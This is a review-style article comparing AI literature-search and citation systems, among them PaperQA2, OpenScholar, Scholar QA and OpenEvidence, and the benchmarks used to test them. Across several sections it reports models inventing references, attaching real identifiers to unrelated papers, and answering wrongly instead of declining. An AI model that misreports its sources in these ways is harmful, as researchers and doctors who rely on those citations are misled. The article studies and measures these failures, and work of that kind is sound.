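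The sample is small, and the graders agreed on 31 of the 40 statements that more than one of them graded. The researchers also classified the errors themselves, so the breakdown by type is less reliable than the totals. Wikipedia is a modest standard too. Volunteers write it, and about a quarter of the sampled statements had a citation that did not support them. Beating it does not show that WikiCrow could match a specialist's review article. In WikiCrow's own articles, the citation did not support the statement in about one cited statement in seven.

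### Searching for contradictions

The same team used PaperQA2 to look for contradictions between papers, a task too large for people to do systematically. Their system, ContraCrow, extracts claims from a paper, searches the literature for evidence against each one, and rates how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 10. In one case, a 2010 study had linked high levels of a protein called LEF1 to longer survival in colorectal cancer, and ContraCrow found a 2011 study that linked high levels to shorter survival.

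The researchers ran ContraCrow on 93 randomly chosen biology papers. It flagged 2.34 claims per paper, counting ratings of 8 or more as contradictions. Experts examined 100 of the flagged claims, along with ContraCrow's reasoning and the passages it cited, and agreed with 70%. The researchers estimate from this that there are at least 1.64 real contradictions per paper. A contradiction doesn't necessarily mean that either paper is wrong, since later work often refines an earlier finding.

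The 70% is probably too high. The researchers worried that seeing ContraCrow's reasoning might sway the experts, so they ran a second test without it. They gave five experts a mix of flagged and unflagged claims, with the passages that ContraCrow had considered. The experts' yes-or-no verdicts matched ContraCrow's on 60.4% of claims and one another's on 75.5%. The researchers suspect that ContraCrow is overconfident, and its ratings support this, since experts were no more likely to agree with a rating of 9 or 10 than with an 8.

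In an earlier test, ContraCrow wrongly flagged 7% of the true statements that the researchers had written from LitQA2 questions. It flagged 6.85% of all claims in the 93 papers, so an equally high rate of false alarms there could account for nearly everything it found. The experts' agreement suggests that the false alarm rate in the papers was lower, but when contradictions are rare, even a low rate produces many wrong flags. ContraCrow is better suited to giving researchers a list of claims to check than to measuring how often biology papers conflict.

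### Open answers, figures and supplementary files

PaperQA2 reads only text, and a paper's most important result is often in a figure. White, Braza and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing PaperQA3*, announced a version that also reads figures and tables. They work at Edison Scientific, which employs several of PaperQA2's developers. Their example concerns AlphaFold2, a 2021 system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A figure in the original AlphaFold2 paper shows that removing one part of the design, which many researchers believed was crucial, made only a modest difference. The text does not mention this. PaperQA3 found the figure and zoomed in to estimate the size of the effect.

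PaperQA3's agent requests individual figures instead of receiving every figure from every candidate paper, because irrelevant ones can confuse the model. It also has more freedom to inspect documents and decide when to answer. White and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 15% to 45% over PaperQA2, depending on the test. The system also checks whether a paper has been retracted and whether a journal is predatory, meaning that it charges authors without properly reviewing their work. These checks address unreliable sources, a problem that more accurate reading cannot fix, but the announcement includes no measurements of how well they work.

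Edison Scientific also replaced the test. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes about 1,900 tasks in biology research, including LitQA3, the successor to LitQA2. LitQA3 has 168 questions, most of them new. Like LitQA2, it requires the system to find a specific paper and read the full text, but the system has to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list. Multiple choice had made LitQA2 easier to grade but less realistic. Skarlinski and colleagues had noticed that PaperQA2 sometimes got a LitQA2 question right without citing the intended paper, because another source ruled out some of the options or provided enough evidence for a guess.

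OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, using web search and other tools, has the best LitQA3 score on the leaderboard for Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, at 85%. The best score on questions about supplementary files, the extra material published with a paper, is only 37%. Laurent and colleagues suspect this score is low because the files come in many formats, including spreadsheets, PDFs and images.

Each question about a figure or table can be asked in three ways. The model may receive the figure or table as an image, receive the whole paper, or have to find the paper itself.

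| Best score | Image supplied | Paper supplied | Model must find the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 66% | 64% | 43% |
| Tables | 95% | 88% | 70% |

GPT-5.2 had the best score in all three versions of the figure test, so the first row describes a single model. Its score fell by only 2 points when it had to locate the figure within the paper, but by another 21 when it also had to find the paper. Even when given the right figure, it got about a third of the questions wrong or left them unanswered, so better search would solve only part of the problem.

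The models on the leaderboard date from late 2025 and early 2026. Newer ones may well score much higher than 37% and 43% on supplementary files and figures. The leaderboard also covers only general-purpose models and omits PaperQA3. White and colleagues say its high-effort setting beat GPT-5.2 Pro on the tests they chose.

Another LABBench2 task, on choosing sources, requires the model to explain why experts excluded a study from a systematic review (a review that gathers all the evidence on a question by a fixed method). The best score is 90%. But each question includes the fact that experts rejected the study, so the score does not show whether a literature assistant would notice the problem unprompted.

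### Developers who write their own tests

All these results come from people who both wrote the tests and built the systems. LitQA2 guided the design of PaperQA2, so PaperQA2 may do better on LitQA2 than on other questions. To check for this, Skarlinski and colleagues added the last 101 questions after doing most of the engineering. PaperQA2 was about as accurate on these as on the first 147, so they concluded that they had not tuned it too closely to the test.

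Their figures for answer precision are less reassuring. Precision was about 10 points lower on new questions than on old ones with each of the three language models they tested in the system.

| Model in the system | Accuracy: first 147 | Accuracy: new 101 | Precision: first 147 | Precision: new 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 64.4% | 63.7% | 91.3% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8% | 59.4% | 93.2% | 83.0% |
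| Claude 3 Opus | 59.0% | 54.5% | 93.9% | 82.6% |

With GPT-4-Turbo, this means wrong answers rose from about 6 to about 14 per 100 questions. With the other two models, they roughly tripled, from about 4 to 11 or 12. The new questions may have been harder, which would affect all three models alike, and the margins of error are wide. But the argument for PaperQA2 rests on how seldom it is wrong, and it was wrong more often on unseen questions. Even so, 14 wrong answers per 100 questions is well below the experts' 24.

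Other groups have since used the tests. The *LABBench2* page in Inspect Evals, a catalogue of evaluations from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a June 2026 rerun in which GPT-5.2 with tools scored 79.9% on LitQA3, compared with the 81.5% reported by the developers. The rerun left out 9 of the 168 answers because the model judge refused to grade them. If all 9 were wrong, the score would be about 76%. The rerun therefore roughly reproduced the developers' result, but because it used the same questions, it cannot show whether those questions are representative.

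The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a model for programming, reports LitQA2 scores with and without PaperQA2 as a tool. Scores were much higher with the tool, but the assessors had loaded it with only the papers that LitQA2 draws on. Searching those papers is far easier than searching the whole literature.

The most informative outside test comes from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a tool that searches Europe PMC, a large database of life-science papers, and returns the relevant sentences. Its developers turned 91 LitQA2 questions into open questions and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a newer model than those on the LABBench2 leaderboard. They also tested OpenScholar's 8-billion-parameter model, which was built to write reviews and is better judged on those. The rates below are calculated from their figures.

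| Per 100 open LitQA2 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 from memory | 18 | 82 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 70 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 with the EMBL tool | 79 | 17 | 4 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 34 | 51 | 15 |

The first row supports the design of LitQA2, since a much stronger model could still answer few of the questions from memory nearly two years after they appeared. The model also gave an answer to every question, which shows that a model may rarely decline to answer when it has no documents. The comparison between search tools is less certain. The developers kept only questions whose papers are available in full in Europe PMC, which favors their own tool. Web search could also have had an unfair advantage, because some LitQA2 questions are online. Skarlinski and colleagues had to discard some of their experts' results after finding that a Google search returned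 the questions.

There is now evidence independent of PaperQA2's developers that retrieval makes a large difference. But none of these groups repeated the comparison with human experts, so the evidence that PaperQA2 is more precise than people still comes only from its developers.

### What accuracy leaves out

LABBench2 reports only accuracy, so a system gains nothing by declining to answer, whereas LitQA2's precision score rewarded well-chosen refusals. Blind guessing does help less on open questions, where it is hardly ever right, than on questions with four options, where it succeeds a quarter of the time. But a model with a vague idea of the answer will still score better by giving it than by declining.

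We also can't tell from accuracy alone how often a system misleads its users. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 85% on LitQA3, so it did not answer 15 of every 100 questions correctly. If it declined most of those 15, it is much safer to rely on than PaperQA2 was in 2024, when PaperQA2 gave 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. If it answered them all, it gives slightly more wrong answers than PaperQA2 did, though on questions without options to choose from.

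The EMBL developers' results on four other sets of biology tasks, including laboratory protocols and DNA sequences, show how misleading this can be. Giving their tool to GPT-4o, an older model, left its average accuracy at 35%. By that measure the tool was useless. But GPT-4o declined more often, and its wrong answers fell from 35 to about 30 per 100. With GPT-5.4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.6%, but the model also declined less often, and its wrong answers went up from about 35 to 38. (The runs with the tool used only about 80% of the questions, so small differences may not mean much.)

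Whether PaperQA2 or the experts do better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, they are practically level. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed gives PaperQA2 66 − 12 = 54 points per 100 LitQA2 questions and the experts 68 − 24 = 44. If it loses 3 points, PaperQA2 scores 30 and the experts −4. A penalty seems closer to real use, at least for someone looking up a detail before an experiment, because a refusal means another search while a wrong answer may waste weeks of work. Test developers could let readers choose the penalty. If they published the abstention rate next to accuracy, as *EMBL AI Librarian* in effect does, readers could work out the number of wrong answers and calculate the score themselves.

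## From 2024: written literature reviews with citations

Each LitQA2 question has one right answer, found in one paper. A researcher who is new to a topic is more likely to ask something like "What is known about napping and memory in older people?" No single paper answers that, and two experts could choose different papers and write different but good reviews. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, a set of tests for AI systems that assist with research, point out that reference answers would not solve the problem of scoring such reviews, because graders would still need to know the subject deeply and the best answer changes as new research appears.

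Covering more of a topic also makes citation precision harder to maintain. An assistant that writes two sentences about one nap trial can easily have perfect citation precision. If it also covers nap length, sleep stages and dementia, the answer is more useful but has more chances to misreport a source. Citation recall doesn't measure coverage, because it only concerns statements that are in the answer. To measure coverage, somebody has to decide what a good answer should contain. In *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a language model extracts the essential facts from a human-written related-work section, then checks whether the generated text includes them.

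Even a text with all the right facts may be a poor synthesis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review, argues that a trustworthy synthesis should separate what a study observed from how its authors interpret it, and should separate results that others have reproduced from those of a single laboratory. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, finds that systems are getting better at summarising individual papers but still struggle to relate papers to one another.

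### How OpenScholar revises its drafts

Asai and colleagues released OpenScholar as a preprint in 2024, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026. To answer a review question, the system searches its store of 45 million papers, Semantic Scholar and the web, and a reranker picks the ten best passages. The preprint's tests used an earlier collection that ended in January 2023, so newer papers had to come from Semantic Scholar or the web.

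After writing a first draft, the language model writes up to three comments on it. For the nap question, one might be that the draft discusses only healthy people and should add studies of people with dementia. If a comment identifies missing content, the model also writes a search query, and the system adds the passages it finds to the old ones. The model then revises the draft to address each comment in turn, before a final check of the citations.

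Asai and colleagues tested the pipeline with GPT-4o and with OpenScholar-8B, a small model they trained for the purpose. To produce the training data, they had a larger model write questions based on paper abstracts and answer them using the same pipeline. When the larger model compared its first and final drafts, it picked the first about 20% of the time, because repeated editing had made the final one worse or more repetitive.

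The researchers also removed steps one at a time and measured citation F1, the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, on 100 computer science questions.

| Citation F1 | OpenScholar-8B | OpenScholar with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 47.9 | 39.5 |
| Without the reranker | 28.2 | 22.9 |
| Without comments and revision | 50.2 | 31.0 |
| Without the final citation check | 44.0 | 30.6 |

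Choosing the right passages mattered most. Revision helped GPT-4o but not the small model, and the researchers suggest that stronger models benefit more from their own feedback.

### What ScholarQABench measures

The same team built ScholarQABench, a test with 2,967 questions written by experts. Six researchers with PhDs wrote 2,759 questions on biomedicine and neuroscience. They did not write answers because of the cost, so these questions test only citations. Computer scientists with PhDs wrote another 100, and two annotators per question listed the key points that a good answer should contain. PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in computer science, biomedicine and physics wrote the last 108 and answered them without using language models, taking an average of 56 minutes per answer. The preprint mentions 208 long answers by experts, which seems to mean these 108 plus the 100 lists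 of key points.

The "correctness" score applies to the 100 computer science questions. Covering the key points makes up 60% of the score, and essential points count twice as much as optional ones. The other 40% depends on length, expertise, citations and excerpts from sources. The score therefore combines coverage and presentation. A model judge assigns all the marks and does not check each statement for truth.

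On this measure, OpenScholar-8B scored 51.1, compared with 45.0 for GPT-4o answering from memory and 45.6 for PaperQA2. These scores, from the preprint's results table, put it ahead by 6.1 and 5.5 percentage points, but the abstract gives the leads as 5% and 7%. With GPT-4o in the pipeline, OpenScholar scored 57.7.

Much of the lead over GPT-4o probably comes from the marks for citations and excerpts. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that systems that don't provide these tend to score badly even if they do well on everything else. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Scholar QA, a later system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also helped to build OpenScholar. The paper uses the same 100 questions but reports the score for key points separately.

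| | Key points | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet from memory | 61.5 | 55.9 |
| OpenAI's o1-mini from memory | 62.3 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4o from memory | 59.7 | 47.5 |
| Scholar QA with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0 | 61.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 49.3 | 53.5 |
| PaperQA2 | 38.7 | 51.4 |

All three models covered more key points from memory than any system that retrieved papers. GPT-4o's score is inflated because the annotators saw its answers before finalising their lists of key points, but this does not apply to the other two. For well-known topics in computer science, retrieval may add little to what an answer covers, and mainly gives readers a way to check it.

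The comparison with PaperQA2 has a different weakness. Its developers did not release their collection of papers, so Asai and colleagues gave PaperQA2 only freely accessible papers that their own searches had found. PaperQA2 might have done better with its own collection. Even so, its citation F1 on the computer science questions was 48.0, almost the same as OpenScholar-8B's 47.9, and it scored higher on two of the other three sets of review questions.

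### Invented references without retrieval

Asai and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer from memory and list the papers it had used, then checked whether the titles existed. In computer science, it listed an average of 5.74 papers per answer, of which 4.52 (78.7%) did not exist. In biomedicine, it listed an average of 5.24, of which 4.97 (94.8%) did not exist. The preprint's abstract gives the rate as 78 to 90%, which is too low for biomedicine. OpenScholar-8B cited no invented papers in either field.

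Even when GPT-4o cited real papers, their abstracts seldom supported the statements it cited them for. Its citation F1 on the computer science questions was 0.1 out of 100.

These rates are far higher than the 18% that Walters and Wilder found for the older GPT-4 in 2023, probably because their study used undergraduate essay topics, while ScholarQABench asks specialised questions about research. Newer systems do much better. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study in cardiology, found no invented references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh in a list. Nine of the ten were on one emerging topic, for which the list had to include 22 articles.

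### "On par with human experts"

The preprint's abstract describes OpenScholar's citation accuracy as "on par with human experts". This comparison covers the 108 questions that experts had answered. A small model checked each sentence in the experts' and the systems' answers against the passages cited in that sentence.

| | Average words | Papers cited | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
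| Experts | 290 | 6.0 | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 579 | 21.6 | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 716 | 9.8 | 38.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o from memory | 281 | 3.8 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| PaperQA2 | 167 | 3.1 | 53.1% | 42.2% |

OpenScholar-8B matched the experts on this measure, but OpenScholar with GPT-4o did not. PaperQA2 had the highest precision. Its answers were by far the shortest and scored lowest for coverage.

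The experts' own scores are suspiciously low. They had copied the paragraph that supported each citation, so it is hard to believe that more than half of their citations were bad. Asai and colleagues think the measure may be too strict, because it scores each sentence separately and a citation in the next sentence often provides the support. They also used the formula of Gao and colleagues, which gives a citation no credit unless its statement has full support. If the measure causes most of the failures, two sets of answers could score about the same even if one had many more bad citations. We therefore can't tell from this result how often OpenScholar's citations support its statements.

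### Do experts just prefer longer answers?

The researchers then asked 16 experts to compare the systems' answers with the human ones. Twelve of them had also written answers, but none judged answers to their own questions. The experts preferred OpenScholar-8B's answer 51% of the time and the human one 37%, and rated the rest as ties. When OpenScholar used GPT-4o, they preferred its answer 70% of the time and the human one 23%. They preferred GPT-4o's answers from memory to the human ones only 32% of the time.

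OpenScholar's advantage was mainly in coverage. On a five-point scale, the experts rated the small model's answers 0.7 points higher than the human-written ones for coverage, but 0.4 lower for relevance and 0.3 lower for organisation.

But longer answers can cover more, and OpenScholar's were at least twice as long as the experts'. The answers in the *Nature* version of the paper are longer still. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), the experts' answers averaged 424 words, and those from the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447.

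Length alone does not explain why experts liked the answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise its answers to 50 of the questions, to an average of 333 words. Experts preferred the summaries to the human answers, or rated the two equal, for 75% of the questions, almost the same as the 77% for the full answers. GPT-4o's answers from memory, at 281 words, were about as long as the human answers but won or tied only 46% of the time.

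The test did not include OpenScholar-8B, which had a much smaller lead and might have lost it at equal length. The test shows that experts were not simply rewarding extra words, but they may still have been rewarding breadth, since a summary of a long answer keeps much of its breadth. Breadth is a real advantage if the statements are accurate.

It is less clear whether the experts noticed inaccurate statements. They spent about five minutes on each comparison, which is barely enough time to read both answers and not enough to check the cited papers. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have focused more on the quality of the writing than on facts or citations. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations. The experts liked OpenScholar with GPT-4o best, even though its citations scored worse than the small model's and the experts'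 own.

One comparison was about ways to cool tiny particles that physicists hold in place with light. The expert preferred OpenScholar's answer because it had more detail, but complained that it cited theoretical papers for experimental techniques and that some of the papers it cited were not the most representative in the field. Someone new to the field would probably not have noticed either problem.

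Asai and colleagues list similar limitations. OpenScholar does not always find the most representative papers, and its answers can contain errors or unsupported statements, especially with the small model. It cannot use papers behind paywalls. The questions leave out the social sciences and most of engineering, and there are only 108 human answers. In a Nature Asia press release (2026), the researchers also stress that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

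### Later systems and a revised test

Scholar QA, the later system from Ai2, first extracts word-for-word quotes from the passages it finds. It then sorts the quotes into an outline and writes the answer section by section. Readers can click on a citation and often see the excerpt it refers to.

At first, Scholar QA wrote only from these quotes. When a search found little of use, it discussed the quotes instead of answering the question. Singh and colleagues therefore allowed the model to write from memory in such cases and instructed it to cite that text as "LLM Memory". This tells readers which statements have no retrieved source, if the model applies the label reliably. Answers average about 2,400 words, which leaves readers a lot to check. Among 383 neutral or negative written comments from users, incorrect or missing references were the second most common complaint, after requests for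 more detail.

Singh and colleagues also scored citations on the 100 computer science questions. Scholar QA got 48.1, OpenScholar with GPT-4o got 25.9 and PaperQA2 got 25.3. On the same questions, Asai and colleagues had reported 39.5 for OpenScholar with GPT-4o and 48.0 for PaperQA2. The studies used different model judges and ran PaperQA2 with different retrieval systems, so the scores are comparable only within each study.

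The computer science part of ScholarQABench evolved into ScholarQA-CS2 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026), which is now part of AstaBench. ScholarQA-CS2 uses 100 questions that people typed into OpenScholar's public demo. Length no longer counts directly toward the score, which is the average of citation precision, citation recall, the share of paragraphs that address the question, and coverage of key points.

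A model judge now extracts the key points from the answers of ten AI systems and groups them. This is cheaper than hiring experts, but it favours the systems that contribute answers. When Bragg and colleagues left out the answers of one system at a time, three of the five systems they tested lost 2.5 points on average.

OpenScholar-8B scored 58.0 on ScholarQA-CS2 and cost less than half a cent per answer. The best version of Scholar QA scored 88.7, and two commercial literature assistants, Elicit and SciSpace, scored about 85. Bragg and colleagues attribute these three systems' lead mainly to their citation scores. A citation without a supporting quote earns at most half marks, so a system can raise its score by displaying quotes as well as by choosing better sources.

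The judge also doesn't check that a cited paper exists or that a quote appears in it, so a system that invented both could score well. Bragg and colleagues therefore discarded the quotes from systems that had no access to real literature.

They also compared the scores with experts' rankings of six systems. Agreement was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to 0.80 without Elicit, whose answers the experts consistently disliked despite its high score.

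### References that exist "by construction"

OpenScholar's model cites passages by number, and each number corresponds to a paper the system has fetched. If the software builds the reference list from its own records, the model can't make up a title. Such a tool has no invented references "by construction", which is why Times Higher Education could describe OpenScholar as "hallucination-free".

In *AskChem*, Yan, Martiniani and colleagues (2026) tested what retrieval adds to a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AskChem is a database of 2.4 million claims that language models extracted from 147,000 chemistry papers. Each claim comes with a quote and the paper's DOI. The researchers compared GPT-5.5 alone, GPT-5.5 with AskChem, and some other tools on 30 questions that each required several papers to answer.

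| | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 with AskChem | Edison Scientific's agent | Google's NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOIs that exist | 88.3% | 100% | 99.1% | 93.7% |
| Verified DOIs per answer | 9.6 | 18.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Cited papers on topic | 65.8% | 86.6% | 89.7% | 78.9% |

On a question about catalysts that convert carbon dioxide, 6 of the 14 DOIs that GPT-5.5 gave from memory did not exist. When it used AskChem, it gave 22 DOIs, and all of them existed. AskChem's developers wrote the test, which has only 30 questions, but the comparison is useful because it uses the same model with and without AskChem. It also shows that a current model still gets references wrong without retrieval, though far less often than GPT-4o did.

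A DOI is an imperfect test of whether a reference is real, because a real paper can be cited with a mistyped DOI and an invented one with another work's DOI. The second problem may partly explain why only about two thirds of the papers GPT-5.5 cited from memory were on topic. NotebookLM's 93.7% shows that even a tool that searches for sources can give DOIs that don't exist.

More importantly, a sentence can misstate the paper it cites even when the reference list is controlled. Suppose the third passage fetched for the nap question reports that naps improved recall in students, and the assistant writes that naps improve recall in people over 65, citing passage 3. The link leads to a real paper, but that paper does not support the sentence. AskChem makes such mistakes easier to find by storing a quote with every claim. But Yan and colleagues caution that the quote shows only where a claim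 came from, not that the system interpreted the source correctly.

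## 2024 to 2025: real sources that do not support the statement

Counting invented references is a poor way to judge a literature assistant that cites from a database of real papers. Someone has to open the cited papers and compare them with the answer. Some chatbot studies did this by hand. In *Prompt matters*, a study of answers about Peyronie's disease (a urological condition), two reviewers checked whether each cited source was real and contained the information. Checking by hand works for one disease, but it is too slow for thousands of answers from models that change every few months.

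Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, automated the comparison for medical questions. Their tool, SourceCheckup, uses GPT-4 to write the questions, split the answers into statements, and judge whether the sources support them. The preprint covers 1,200 questions, five models and more than 40,000 statement-source pairs. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a new version of the study published in *Nature Communications* in April 2025, covers 800 questions, seven models and about 58,000 pairs.

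### How SourceCheckup judges an answer

According to the preprint, the researchers collected 400 pages from each of three websites: the Mayo Clinic's information for patients, UpToDate's articles for doctors, and r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks medical questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page. New questions have an advantage over published test sets, which models may have memorised.

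Each model gave a short answer with web links as sources. GPT-4 then split the answer into statements that a reader could check separately. For example, it made two statements from a sentence saying that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain gene variant develop iron-overload disease.

The software downloaded the linked pages and gave GPT-4 every pairing of a statement with a source, so an answer with three statements and two sources produced six pairs. A statement counted as supported if at least one source in the answer supported it. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because some models put a footnote after each statement while others list their links at the end, which makes it hard to tell which source was meant to support which statement.

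Under this rule, a statement passes even if its footnote points to the wrong source, as long as another source in the answer supports it. Every statement fails in an answer that has no sources. The measure is therefore closer to citation recall than to citation precision.

Doctors checked each step. One doctor found that all 100 questions in a sample matched their pages, and that GPT-4 had extracted 330 statements correctly and missed 6. Three doctors then judged 284 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the doctors on 88% of these, while the doctors agreed with one another on about 85%. It is fairer to compare GPT-4 with each doctor separately, because a majority verdict removes individual slips and is easier to match. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors about 85% of the time on average, about as often as they agreed with one another.

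It also did not seem to favour its own answers. The 284 pairs came from GPT-4, and it agreed with the doctors on 89% of 100 pairs from Anthropic's Claude 2.1.

### At best, about half the answers had full support

These are the preprint's results, from January 2024.

| | Links that work | Working links that support no statement | Statements with support | Answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
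| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 4% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 44% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 65% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 65% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 68% | 14% | 8% |

The journal version reports similar results for newer models. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, which sometimes contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers had at least one unsupported statement.

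The four models without search often gave links that led nowhere. Wu and colleagues looked for a sample of these links in the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages, and found no more than 6.5% of the sampled links from any model. The models probably invented nearly all the others, rather than linking to pages that had since disappeared. Many of the working links were useless too, including 44% of GPT-4's, which supported nothing in the answer. Checking only whether a link works would not have caught these.

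Web search almost eliminated both problems, yet 31% of statements still lacked support. One reason is that GPT-4 with web search gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, although the prompt asked for them. If those answers were of average length, they contained about two thirds of the unsupported statements, and about 87% of statements in the other answers had support. This estimate is rough and may not hold for GPT-4o, but it suggests that much of the lack of support came from missing citations rather than bad ones. Missing citations are less deceptive because the reader can see that they are missing.

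Doctors examined 110 statements that GPT-4 had judged unsupported in answers from the search version, and agreed that 105 were unsupported. GPT-4 therefore raised few false alarms, but this check did not measure how many unsupported statements GPT-4 missed.

Unsupported statements also tended to occur in the same answers. The search version made about 6.2 statements per answer, so if each had independently had a 69% chance of being supported, only about 10% of answers would have been fully supported, but 54% were. Answers without any sources explain part of this clustering, and the type of question probably explains more. The search version fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions from the Mayo Clinic's pages but only around 30% of those to questions from Reddit.

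Wu and colleagues point out that a single page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions are more open-ended and need several sources. They also suggest that some of the Reddit questions contain false premises, which models tend to accept. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), the researchers' account for general readers, warns that the models therefore do worst for the patients who may need them most. Literature reviews may have the same problem, because their questions also need many sources and may have no settled answer.

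All these models are now old. In a more recent comparison, *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check medical citations and used it on answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-5 made more claims but had a similar rate of hallucination, so it probably made more unsupported claims per answer. The researchers tried seven ways of asking for citations, and the format strongly affected the results. Some of the differences between published error rates may therefore be due only to the instructions.

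### OpenEvidence and the limits of checking existence

OpenEvidence is a RAG system that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave it 150 prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in the answers. They confirmed no invented references. Three abstracts had attribution errors, and most of the references were recent and from high-impact journals.

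This is strong evidence that OpenEvidence rarely invents references. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven evaluations, also reports that OpenEvidence avoided invented citations, although its accuracy varied in complex cases. But Lotan and colleagues state that they did not assess whether the references support OpenEvidence's claims. The audit would have had the same result even if 500 of the 4,979 papers had not supported the sentences that cited them.

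A model can also have a low rate of invented references because its citations are too vague to look up. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compares five models' advice on surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations, while DeepSeek had invented 13 of its 39. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had invented none of its 40, but 34 of them mentioned a guideline without enough detail to identify it.

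### OpenBioRQ: real identifiers, wrong papers

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) tested both whether each cited source exists and whether it supports the statement. OpenBioRQ is a collection of 12,553 unsettled biomedical questions, such as whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. Jeong chose open questions because a model that knows the accepted answer may also know which source people usually cite for it, and can reproduce both without checking that the source supports the answer.

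The models worked as agents and could use ten tools for up to ten rounds before answering, including searches of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and of a register of clinical trials. Jeong then audited 4,863 citations from GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, which anyone can download and run. About 35 citations (0.7%) had an identifier that did not exist. For the rest, a language model read the title and abstract of the cited work and judged whether it supported the claim fully, partially or not at all. Jeong calls the last group "wrong-paper" citations.

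| | Real citations judged | Wrong paper, judged by GLM-5.1 | Wrong paper, judged by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

(The counts are for the first judge. The second judged slightly more citations.)

In one answer, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine was still about 91% effective against symptomatic disease, and cited a PubMed identifier. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the identifier belonged to an eye study that does not mention vaccines.

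PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so a mistyped or made-up number usually belongs to some other paper. Trial registration numbers have many more gaps, which may be why most of the nonexistent identifiers from GLM-5.1, the only model with many of them, were trial numbers. The 0.7% includes only identifiers that matched no record, so the share that the models made up could be much higher.

Earlier studies of ChatGPT's references found the same problem. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 invented references, and 21 of these DOIs led to unrelated articles. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 37% of references had the wrong PubMed identifier, about five times the share that were invented. Software could prevent many of these errors by copying the identifier from the record the system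 retrieved.

GLM-5.1 was both a judge and one of the models tested, which could have biased the 15.9% figure. But it rated its own citations the worst, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the three models in the same order. Rechecking 149 citations against the full text gave 16.1%, so relying on abstracts does not seem to have inflated the rate. However, people without medical expertise who checked a sample flagged fewer citations than the model judges did, and Jeong has not yet compared the judges with experts.

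The boundary between partial and no support matters more. GLM-5.1 rated 46.7% of citations as partially supported and 37.4% as fully supported, while Claude Opus 4.7 rated 28.1% as partially supported and about 61% as fully supported. Jeong had 25 partial cases judged again by a stricter rule, and 10 moved to no support. On that basis, Jeong estimates that wrong-paper citations make up at most about 25% of the total. The audit only narrows their rate to between about one in ten and one in four.

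Checking a few citations in an answer may miss the bad ones. Jeong looked at answers that met the test's requirement to cite real evidence but contained a wrong-paper citation. In 73% of them, at least one other citation supported its claim. Wrong-paper citations were about as common in answers that met the requirement as in those that did not.

Jeong also had a language model write reference answers for some of the questions. Nearly all the PubMed identifiers in these answers existed, but about 74% led to papers that did not support the claim they were cited for. Jeong therefore did not use these citations to grade the agents. Other developers who grade against model-written answers should probably check the citations first.

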